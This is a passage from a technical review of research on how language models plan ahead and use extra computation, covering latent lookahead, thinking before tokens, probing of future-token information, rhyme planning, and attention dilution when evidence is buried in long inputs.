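Using random strings did not change the number of layers, parameters or extra positions. Accuracy hardly fell in two of the tasks, so most of the gain there cannot have come from information about likely continuations. The models had probably learned to use the extra positions for intermediate computation. This result is surprising for the satisfiability task, which the researchers chose because examining continuations should help. They suggest that the design may be partly responsible, because it does not mark which tokens are real and which are sampled.

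Some of the sharp fall in the inflection task may be due to unfamiliar input, because the models were trained with realistic continuations and given random ones only in the test. But the continuations probably did matter in this task, since equally unfamiliar input did little harm in the other two. A model trained with random continuations from the start would give a cleaner comparison.

Prystawski and colleagues ran a similar control in their Bayes-net experiment and got a different result, as steps through irrelevant variables did not help. Whether extra tokens help through their content or only by allowing more computation therefore depends on the task and the model.

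### Lookahead in hidden states

Sampling a continuation means committing to particular tokens, which may be wrong. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann et al., 2026) presents a method that looks ahead without sampling. The paper illustrates it with a small Sudoku in which the first blank could be 1 or 3. A later blank can only be 3, which leaves 1 for the first. A model that fills in the blanks from left to right would benefit from working on the later blank before it writes anything.

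In their method, called latent lookahead, the model reads the puzzle and then feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were the next token. It repeats this $\tau$ times, producing $\tau$ latent tokens $z_1, \dots, z_\tau$. Training teaches each latent token to predict one of the coming tokens of the answer. If $x_i$ is the last token before the lookahead, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p(x_{i+j} \mid x_{\le i}, z_1, \dots, z_\tau)$$

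Training also uses the ordinary next-token loss. The latent tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so progress on a later cell can change the prediction for the first. The model then writes only the first token of the answer and continues one token at a time, with the latent tokens still available.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch on Sudokus, mazes and ProsQA, a set of puzzles that ask which of two points in a network can be reached from a starting point. One comparison model had ordinary training. Another received as many pause tokens before its answer as there were latent tokens. Pause tokens are filler tokens that add positions but no content.

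| Task | Latent lookahead | Pause tokens | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 93.5% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 35.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| ProsQA | 91.8% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| 7×7 maze | 21.5% | 19.5% | 18.5% |

The clearest benefit is on the large Sudokus, where latent lookahead nearly tripled accuracy and filler did not help. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the input contains everything needed to solve it, and every error is a failure to work it out. The maze result is much weaker, since two percentage points on 200 test mazes is four mazes.

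Pause tokens are an incomplete control because a model processes them all in parallel, whereas each latent token needs another pass through the layers. Noci and colleagues therefore trained a version that made the same number of passes but received feedback only on the last latent token. This version did better than an ordinarily trained model but not as well as the full method, so both the extra passes and the training on future tokens contributed. They also tested multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead during training but does no extra computation when it answers. Its accuracy levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew, while latent lookahead kept improving with more latent tokens.

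On the small Sudokus, lookahead helped more than extra layers did. An ordinary model improved only from 78% with two layers to 80% with 32. A two-layer model with 15 lookahead passes reached 89%, using about as much computation as a 30-layer model.

The researchers also converted the latent tokens into probabilities for the four digits of a small Sudoku. In the example they show, the first latent token moved closer to the correct digit as the model added more latent tokens. Some of the others kept their probability spread over several digits, which a sampled continuation could not do because sampling picks a single digit.

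The benefit has not carried over to larger pretrained models. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to OLMo 2 1B by further training, accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K went from 38.0% to 39.0% with four latent tokens and to 37.9% with six. Qwen2.5 0.5B improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on the same test and did not improve on Sudoku. They trained each of these models only once, so the small differences could be chance. One explanation they offer is that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead without explicit training to do so.

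### Thinking before the next word of ordinary text

A language model can predict most tokens in ordinary text without planning. After "the person is run", the ending "ning" is so likely that extra reasoning is unlikely to help. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate reasoning after every token, including predictable ones, and examined where it helped.

Quiet-STaR gave Mistral 7B further training on web pages, many of them mathematical. After each token, the model wrote a short hidden thought, and a small added network set the relative weights of the predictions made with and without it. Training rewarded thoughts that made the next few tokens of the real text more likely than other thoughts at the same position did.

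On average, the thoughts hardly improved prediction. Most of the gains came on difficult tokens, such as the name of the theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, the next part of the text explained how to make magnesium nitride. In its thought, the model began to write out the reaction, which starts with magnesium, and this helped it predict that the procedure involves heating the metal. Zelikman and colleagues note that in principle thinking would not help a model that already predicts text perfectly, which is consistent with the redundancy argument.

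The training also helped the model answer questions directly. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Training on more general web pages gave lower scores of 8.1% and 42.6%, probably because mathematical pages contain more tokens that thinking helps predict.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) measured how well a model predicts tokens of different difficulty when it thinks for longer, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and solutions to competition mathematics problems. In training, the model made eight attempts at each selected token. For each attempt, it produced a chain of thought and a guess, and it earned a reward when the guess matched the text. The test grouped tokens by how uncertain the original model was about them, using entropy thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

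| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Thinking, before this training | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| Thinking, after this training | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

Without the training, thinking made the model's predictions much worse. The model could already reason about mathematics problems, but predicting the exact next token of someone else's solution is a different task. After training, thinking beat direct prediction by three to four percentage points at every difficulty level, a relative gain of about 8% on the easy tokens and 16% on the hard ones.

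Even the "easy" group excluded the many tokens that were almost certain from the start, so the table provides little evidence about thinking before every token. Some of the improvement may also come from the training data rather than from thinking, because the model that predicted directly had no further training on this kind of text.

### Rewarding a thought for what it adds

A reward for exact matches treats a thought that raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 40% as worthless if the model then guesses something else. The method of Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measures the change in probability instead. For a thought $c$ and the token $x_t$ that actually comes next, the reward is

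$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The first term uses the model's prediction after the thought. The second uses the prediction of a baseline that generates no thought and whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's weights. With base-two logarithms, a thought scores one bit if it doubles the probability of the correct token and minus one bit if it halves that probability.

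Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the reduction in expected log loss. Both losses include the same conditional entropy, which cancels out. In terms of the true probabilities $p$, the expected reward is therefore the reduction in excess:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c)] = D(p \,\|\, \bar{p}) - D(p \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c))$$

If the baseline assigns equal probability to each of the ten digits, no thought about the locker code can produce a positive reward on average, but a correct multiplication would produce a reward of 3.32 bits for the product digit.

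In training, the model wrote 16 thoughts before one randomly chosen token in each document, and the thoughts that did better than the group's average became more likely. In one example, a news report about a school competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model wrote that the article would probably go on to say what the winners receive or how the organisers will display the entries, which narrows down the possible next words.

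Across a set of mathematics and science tests, RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary training on the same amount of text raised it only to 30.9%. After all three versions received the same further training in reasoning, the RLP version scored 42.5%, the original 39.3%, and the version given additional ordinary training 39.9%.

Writing these thoughts takes much more computation than ordinary training, so the researchers also compared the methods at an equal computing budget. Training with RLP on 170 million tokens of reasoning text gave an average score of 43.4% on a slightly different set of tests, while ordinary training on six billion tokens gave 38.0%. RLP also raised the average of a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, from 42.8% to 61.3%. But the RLP-trained model's lead over the original shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both had the same further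 training, which suggests that ordinary reasoning training also provides much of the initial gain.

These tests measure question answering. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also measured text prediction, and report that the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 2.54 to 2.16 bits per token on Wikipedia articles and from 1.54 to 1.24 on reasoning text. They attribute this to the thoughts, but they compared the trained model only with the original one, so the further training may account for part of the difference. The figures are also averages over all tokens, so they do not show whether the benefit was concentrated on difficult tokens, as it was in Quiet-STaR.

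The thoughts had to be long to improve on the original model, which averaged 34.0% on the tests. Models trained with a limit of 64 tokens per thought averaged only 11.5%. A limit of 1,024 tokens gave 38.9% and 2,048 gave 42.2%, but 4,096 added only another 0.04 points.

### Thinking only where it pays

Generating thousands of tokens of thought before every word would take far too much computation, and most words would not benefit. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore train a model to think before a small selection of tokens, starting with easier ones and moving on to harder ones. The model learns the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. The permitted length of the thoughts shrinks during training, and part of the model's reward depends on keeping close to that length. Tian and colleagues report language-modelling results up to 65% better than earlier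 methods, with thoughts 21% as long.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a way to avoid the poor start that Dong and colleagues observed. A teacher model first adds thoughts to ordinary training text, and the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewards thoughts that lead to good continuations.

Another approach is to use thoughts during training and then remove them. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages, the last of which returns it to ordinary next-token prediction without written thoughts. Du and colleagues proposed using their slow lookahead model to generate training data for an ordinary transformer. This moves the lookahead computation from answering to training. It cannot work for every problem, because a model that stored the results of planning for the hardest satisfiability problems in its weights would have to be impractically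 large.

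## How far ahead models plan without being told to

Adding latent lookahead to pretrained models barely improved them, perhaps because they already prepare for later tokens in an ordinary forward pass. A model that is about to call someone "an accountant" has to write "an" before the noun. If its hidden states already encode the noun at that point, a separate lookahead procedure would only repeat the work. The value of explicit lookahead therefore depends on how far ahead models already prepare.

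Researchers measure how far ahead a model plans with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from the larger model's hidden states, such as the token five positions later. An intervention changes the hidden states to see whether the later text changes too. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although continuing the series requires no planning.

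### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes information at the current position to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too. For instance, a model might represent that a story is about a dentist because this helps it predict the next word, and the same information makes "tooth" more likely twenty words later.

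Ordinary training encourages both. Because of attention, the loss at each position depends partly on work done at earlier positions. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The terms with $i=j$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $i<j$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction at a later position $j$, which is how a model learns pre-caching.

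Myopic training removes the terms with $i<j$. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training never shapes those states for later use. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus that of an ordinarily trained model, and it measures how much pre-caching contributes.

Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task where preparing early helps. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a switch. It had to return $x_n$ when the switch was off and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when the switch was on. The sum is much easier to produce if the model computes each sine when its number arrives and only adds them later than if it computes all ten at once.

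The ordinarily trained models learned to compute the sines in advance, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never needed. Their loss in that case, scaled for how rarely the switch was on, was 0.096. Myopic models had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

Ordinary text gave a different result. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each:

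| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the next token, using the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| Cannot read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. The version with borrowed earlier hidden states could devote all its computation to the next token, yet it improved on the ordinary model by only 0.02, so the ordinary model was giving up very little at each position to prepare for later ones. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explained most of the apparent foresight.

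The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But these models started from ordinarily pretrained weights, so part of the gap may have arisen because myopic training disrupted preparation they had already learned. The gap also depended on the task. When Wu and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 design to multiply four-digit by eight-digit numbers, ordinary training reached 99% accuracy and myopic training reached 26%.

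### Preparing for later without choosing a later word

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap on ordinary language. They trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories, again in passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap more than six times as large as in GPT-2. Model size alone cannot explain this, because among the Pythia models the larger ones had larger gaps.

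The gap may arise because simple stories repeat names and phrases. To copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a word, a model typically uses one attention layer to record which token came before each position and another to look up that record. According to Rofin and colleagues, a model trained myopically can learn such two-layer mechanisms only incidentally. But they did not test whether repetition causes the gap, and the GPT-2 passages presumably contained repetition too.

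They also identify a third way for a model to acquire features that do not help predict the next token. A feature is a direction in the hidden states that represents some property of the text. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may carry out a computation that is useful at some positions at others where it is useless. Some information about later text may be present for this reason alone.

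To see which explanation fits a larger model, Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the KL divergence between the predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature at position $i$. A high $Q$ means the feature mainly affects predictions of later tokens. The researchers then trained simple probes to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead and examined which features the probes relied on. High-$Q$ features contributed less than features that mainly affected the prediction of the next token.

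Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The information that makes upcoming words predictable seems to be mostly information the model needs anyway. Pre-caching does occur in Gemma, but features with extreme values of $Q$, high or low, more often concerned code and other formal text. For instance, a model reading a program might track which brackets are still open without having chosen any later token. Pre-caching is therefore broader than planning, and a model can depend on it heavily without planning what to write.

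### The "an accountant" test

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. A model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". This alone is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" even if it had not represented Austin.

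Researchers tested Qwen3 models on descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", and a model can reliably choose "an" only if it has already worked out the noun. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 required "an". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, and among the models in between, larger ones did better.

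The smaller models could produce the right answer without choosing the earlier words to fit it. In a similar test, a sentence described five dogs, four of which had left, and the model had to continue with "is" or "are" followed by the number. Small models got the number right but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the cause inside the models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features people can interpret. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was already active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". Switching off such features made the correct article less likely. On examples the model had got wrong, multiplying their activity by five made the correct article much more likely. Both effects were almost entirely limited to nouns that need "an". Boosting randomly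 chosen features did not help.

Most of the noun feature's effect on the choice of "an" disappeared when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the influence must pass through intermediate steps rather than a direct learned association between the two words. Hanna and Ameisen also consider it unlikely that models treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. Their reason is that the same mechanism appeared with "is 1 dog", which is much less of a fixed phrase.

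This planning reaches only a word or two ahead and does not carry over to every similar task. When the models chose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they got at most 60% of the "la" cases right. They also had few planning features for the nouns that followed, and changing those features had little effect.

### Rhymes

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer span, since the planned word comes at the end of a whole line. At least one model seems to plan that far ahead. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a "rabbit" feature when it wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line was about someone grabbing a carrot. Changing the planned word changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

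Qwen3 models mostly work differently. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme for about 60% of first lines, but usually began the second line with little planning. As the second line neared its end, features that detect this directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match.

To check this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They then removed the final word from both the new and the original second lines, and had the model complete each one while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. The earlier words of the new line therefore didn't make the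 new rhyme more likely, so there was little sign of backward planning.

The models seemed to use a few features to plan short phrases. One feature favoured "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the planned word, but this depended on the strength of the activation.

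Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing with intervention on couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In general text, probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, they could often predict the final word from the hidden states at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. This signal grew stronger with model size in all three families.

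The researchers then replaced the hidden states at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the completed line matched the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the states in every layer:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

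Probes found the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used it there. The other two continued to rely on the rhyme word itself, the last word before the break. In Gemma, the influence moved from that word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads accounted for most of the shift. *What's the plan?* (2026) intervened differently, by adding a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards another rhyme. Ma and Rui report that it found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters still relied on the last word.

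Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines for the replacements, but a check with more prompts gave the same pattern. Their test also doesn't show that Gemma plans a whole line. Gemma might store the rhyme at the line break and still write the rest of the line without regard to it, as Qwen3 seems to.

These results suggest that planning does not depend on scale alone. Qwen3 models planned more as they grew, but Llama 3.1 70B did not use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma model did. Training may be part of the reason. Hanna and Ameisen note that in ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct article before predicting the noun, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning because the model has to continue from its own text. They did not test this, and the models in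 these studies are far weaker than the best current ones.

### A horizon that depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the planning horizon without choosing a word or rhyme to look for. They trained small models on separate tasks and compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then estimated the mutual information between the code for the whole prompt and the code for the hidden state that determines each later token. If the mutual information is high for a distant token, the model may have prepared for that token early.

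On sentences from an artificial grammar, the model's initial computation shared the most information with the first new token and about a fifth as much with the token ten places later. The horizon was longer in path finding, where the model received a list of connections and had to write a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On the shorter paths, its initial computation shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

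Each network also had two correct paths and one wrong one, with no intermediate points in common. Even when the model wrote one correct path, its initial hidden states shared more information with the other correct path than with the wrong one. With ordinary training, they shared 7.6 times as much on short paths and 1.45 times as much on long ones, where the model also solved fewer problems. The model may therefore keep alternatives available before it writes one, much as a program does when it samples several continuations.

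However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change any hidden states, so they cannot say whether the model uses this information. Their measurements can also only be compared within a task, because the absolute values depend on how they compress the hidden states.

### Tele-Lens

A written chain of thought could follow a plan the model has already made. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe called Tele-Lens to look for such plans. It takes the hidden state at any point in the reasoning and tries to predict each of the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, or the final answer.

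The researchers used twelve tasks, each with a fixed set of possible answers. Three required explicit step-by-step work, such as deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times (parity). Five involved mathematics or logic puzzles, and four mainly tested knowledge or reading. They studied Qwen3 32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason on these tasks, and they expected the model they had trained to show the most planning.

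On parity, the probe did no better than chance until the count was finished. For the specially trained model, the probability assigned to the correct answer was 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. In another task, where the model had to decide whether two points in a network lay on the same loop, the probe could read the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop.

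Both models probably had no hidden solution from the start, since they scored near chance on parity and the loop task when they answered without reasoning. The failed probes alone would not prove this, because a model might store information in a form the probe cannot read.

The specially trained model showed limited foresight about the wording as well. The probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined further ahead. It declined more slowly on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Early hidden states were also poor predictors of the reasoning's length, except on parity, where the length of the input largely determines it.

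On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the final answer within the first few tokens. This early signal seems rough, because on almost all tasks it was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning.

The short horizon on the loop task seems to conflict with Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' result on path finding. Different measurements may explain part of this, since hidden states can carry information about a later choice without containing the exact answer. The training also differed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models had to write a short path immediately, which favored working it out early. This is less necessary when a model can trace the connections in its chain of thought.

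### Skipping the written reasoning and ignoring it

Xu and colleagues used the early signal to decide when a model could skip its chain of thought, a method they call chain-of-thought bypass. They let the model write five tokens of reasoning and used the probe to estimate probabilities for the possible answers. If the entropy of these probabilities was below a threshold, they stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly.

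With a strict threshold, Qwen3 32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems. Across all twelve tasks, it skipped an average of 2.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, or roughly one additional error per hundred skips. With a looser threshold, it skipped its reasoning on an average of 6.2% of questions and accuracy fell by 0.37 points, or about six additional errors per hundred skips. The method can identify some easy questions, but it needs a fixed list of answers and saves little on difficult tasks.

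In other research, "bypass" means that the model writes out its reasoning but the answer does not depend on it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests this by measuring how much of the reasoning's influence on the answer passes through the written text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the measure was close to zero in almost every case, so the written reasoning may have contributed little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the measure tended to be higher when problems required several arithmetic steps.

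## Finding evidence buried in a long input

A chain of thought can use only what the model has picked up from its input. If the one relevant sentence is among thousands of others, the model has to find it before it can reason about it. Studies differ on how much a chain of thought helps with the search.

### Questions with up to 80 documents

*Beyond Isolated Capabilities* (Wang, Li and Zeng, 2025) found a clear benefit. The study compared four original models with versions trained further on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Researchers call this training distillation because a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The distilled versions write a long chain of thought before they answer.

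Each question came with 10 to 80 documents on similar subjects, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers placed that document in ten different positions and averaged the scores.

| Model | 10 documents, original | 10 documents, distilled | 80 documents, original | 80 documents, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 62.9% | 47.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.1% | 70.5% | 48.2% | 61.4% |
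| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.6% | 73.4% | 55.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.4% | 83.4% | 71.5% | 76.3% |

The three larger models gained more from distillation when there were more documents, while the smallest gained less. Better memory cannot explain the gains, because without any documents, three of the distilled models did worse than their originals and the fourth did about the same.

With 50 documents, the original models did best when the right one was near the beginning or the end. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model was about equally accurate for most positions in the middle. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, the distilled models went through the documents one at a time and compared each one's details with the question.

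The training may matter as much as the written thoughts. Only prompting the original models to think step by step lowered average accuracy in three of the four, with Llama 3.1 8B dropping from 51.2% to 32.7%. Each question could be answered from a single document, so the results may not carry over to questions that require several.

### The same evidence in a growing text

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came to a much less favourable conclusion in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. They designed two tasks in which the evidence stays the same while the surrounding text grows.

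The first task used a one-line bug inserted into the code of the OLMo language model, such as a missing scaling step in the attention calculation. The tested model received a short description of the bug and between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code, and had to name the file and line containing the bug.

The second task used a log of 25 to 500 bank transfers. Each entry gave the amount and the balances before and after, and exactly one entry was wrong. In one log, an account with $2,909 transferred $2,925 and ended up at −$16. Other logs contained a wrong sum, a payment processed twice, or an update that overwrote an earlier one. The model had to identify the wrong entry and the type of error.

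The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which can answer with or without thinking. Direct answers got much worse as the input grew. Thinking helped on short inputs, but on long ones it did hardly better than answering directly. For the 4-billion-parameter model with thinking, the researchers also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, averaged over all layers and heads:

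| Task | Input length in tokens | Accuracy | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 512 | 50.0% | 0.64 |
| Code | 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 |
| Code | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Bank log | 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 |

The bank log task tests arithmetic as well as search, because the model has to check the sums to find a wrong one. A longer log therefore also means more arithmetic. The longest log has 9,560 tokens, and the thinking budget was 4,000 or 8,000, so the model could not have copied out every entry as it checked it. The code task is closer to pure search, because the description indicates what to look for.

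### Score dilution

Bansal and colleagues attribute the decline to score dilution, in which similar-looking tokens take attention away from the relevant one. Let $s^*$ be the score of the target, the token that holds the evidence. Suppose that $m$ other tokens, the distractors, have scores no more than $\Delta$ below it. Each of them adds at least $e^{s^*-\Delta}$ to the sum that divides every attention weight, so the target's weight is

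$$a^* \le \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + m\,e^{s^*-\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

A target that scores 5 higher than a distractor gets 148 times as much attention. But 10,000 such distractors together get 67 times as much as the target, so the target gets at most 1.5% of the total.

One can also ask how far the target must stand out to be safe. If every other token in an input of $T$ tokens scores at least $\gamma$ below the target, the target's weight is at least $1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\gamma})$. To guarantee a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, the margin has to satisfy

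$$\gamma \ge \ln\frac{(T-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

Getting 90% of the attention requires a margin of about 9.1 with 1,000 tokens and 16.0 with a million. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3. The required margin grows slowly, but a model with fixed weights doesn't automatically produce a wider margin when the input gets longer.

A chain of thought inherits the problem because each new token retrieves information from the input in the same way. What attention delivers to a thinking token $t$ is a mixture,

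$$o_t = a_t^*\,v^* + (1-a_t^*)\,\bar{v}_t$$

where $v^*$ is the content of the target and $\bar{v}_t$ is the weighted average content of everything else. If the target gets 1.5% of the attention, it makes up 1.5% of the mixture. Later tokens can read the thought, but the thought holds only that faint trace of the evidence. Writing more thoughts of this kind doesn't help, and each one adds tokens that compete for attention too. Bansal and colleagues conclude that thinking cannot repair the search unless some thought first gives the evidence a substantial share of attention.

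### Asking a narrower question

Chain of thought can help a model find evidence in a long input by changing its attention queries. A query depends on the model's weights and on the hidden state at the current position, and thinking changes the hidden state. For example, a model looking for a bug in a long program might write "find where the code scales the attention scores", and can then search for that step instead of for bugs in general. If it finds the right line, it can copy the line into its chain of thought and use it directly when it answers.

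The bound also describes a single attention layer. A real model has many layers with many attention heads, and one head that finds the target may be enough. Even a 1.5% share of attention could suffice if the distractors contain nothing that later layers might mistake for the evidence. The required margin also assumes the worst case, in which all other tokens score as high as the margin allows. If most of them score far lower, extra length reduces the target's share only slightly. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, note that the best models now reliably find a single fact in more than a million tokens of unrelated text.

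Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, observed models narrowing their search in this way. They scattered 1 to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. Without thinking, models spread their attention over all the records at once. With thinking, they listed the records, and just before each item certain attention heads focused on the next record. In one passage of about 10,000 tokens, one such head in Qwen3 8B gave the next record roughly 90% of the attention it gave to all the records. This figure excludes attention to the rest of the passage, so it does not show that the head had overcome dilution by ordinary text.

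Switching off heads of this kind made Qwen3 8B fail to produce the next item 60 percentage points more often, compared with 10 points for randomly chosen heads. Once the list was complete, the model no longer needed the original records. Erasing the records' hidden states left accuracy at 97%, while erasing the list's hidden states reduced it to 1%.

Shan and colleagues compared twelve pairs of models or settings and found that thinking improved accuracy by 28 to 63 points, averaged over all lengths and numbers of records. Accuracy with thinking still fell as inputs got longer, and the benefit at long lengths varied. With five records, thinking improved Nemotron 3 4B's accuracy by 50 points at 1,000 tokens and 60 points at 20,000. Gemma 4 E4B's gain shrank from 63 points to 10 over the same range, much as gains did in Bansal and colleagues' tasks.

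Listing also turns one hard search into many easier ones, each of which can fail. If a model misses each record with probability $\gamma_L$ at length $L$, it finds all $N$ with probability $(1-\gamma_L)^N$. At a 5% miss rate, it counts 20 records correctly only 36% of the time. Yen and colleagues found that a larger thinking budget was not enough on tasks that require tracking changes through a long input.

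### Training on the input before answering

Bansal and colleagues propose using the extra computation to change the queries directly. In test-time training, software adjusts a model's weights on the input in front of it and discards the changes after the answer. Adjusting all the weights is expensive, because the model has to process the whole input again after every change. By their estimate, a single step on 100,000 tokens costs as much as generating 120,000 tokens. Their cheaper method is called query-only test-time training, or qTTT:

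1. The model reads the whole input once, and the software stores the keys and the contents that attention mixes.
2. The software picks a random passage of 128 tokens and measures how well the model predicts each token from the text before it.
3. It adjusts only the weights that produce the queries, so that the predictions improve. Everything stored in step 1 remains valid.
4. After 32 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model answers the question.

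The training adds no information about the answer, but it changes how the model reads its input.

To explain why this should counteract dilution, Bansal and colleagues calculate what happens when training raises the attention on the target. The query $q$ then changes by

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d}}\,(k^* - \bar{k})$$

where $k^*$ is the target's key, $\bar{k}$ is the average of all keys weighted by attention, $d$ is the number of entries in a key and $\eta$ is the step size. The query moves towards the target and away from whatever currently holds the attention. But this calculation assumes that the software knows which token is the target. In practice it trains on random passages without using the question, so only experiments can show whether it helps the model find the evidence.

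In the code task at 10,000 tokens, the share of attention on the evidence was 0.35 with qTTT and 0.12 with thinking, and accuracy was 20.2% and 10.0%, respectively. On the longest bank logs, accuracy was 8.4% with qTTT and 1.0% with thinking. At 512 tokens, thinking did better in both tasks.

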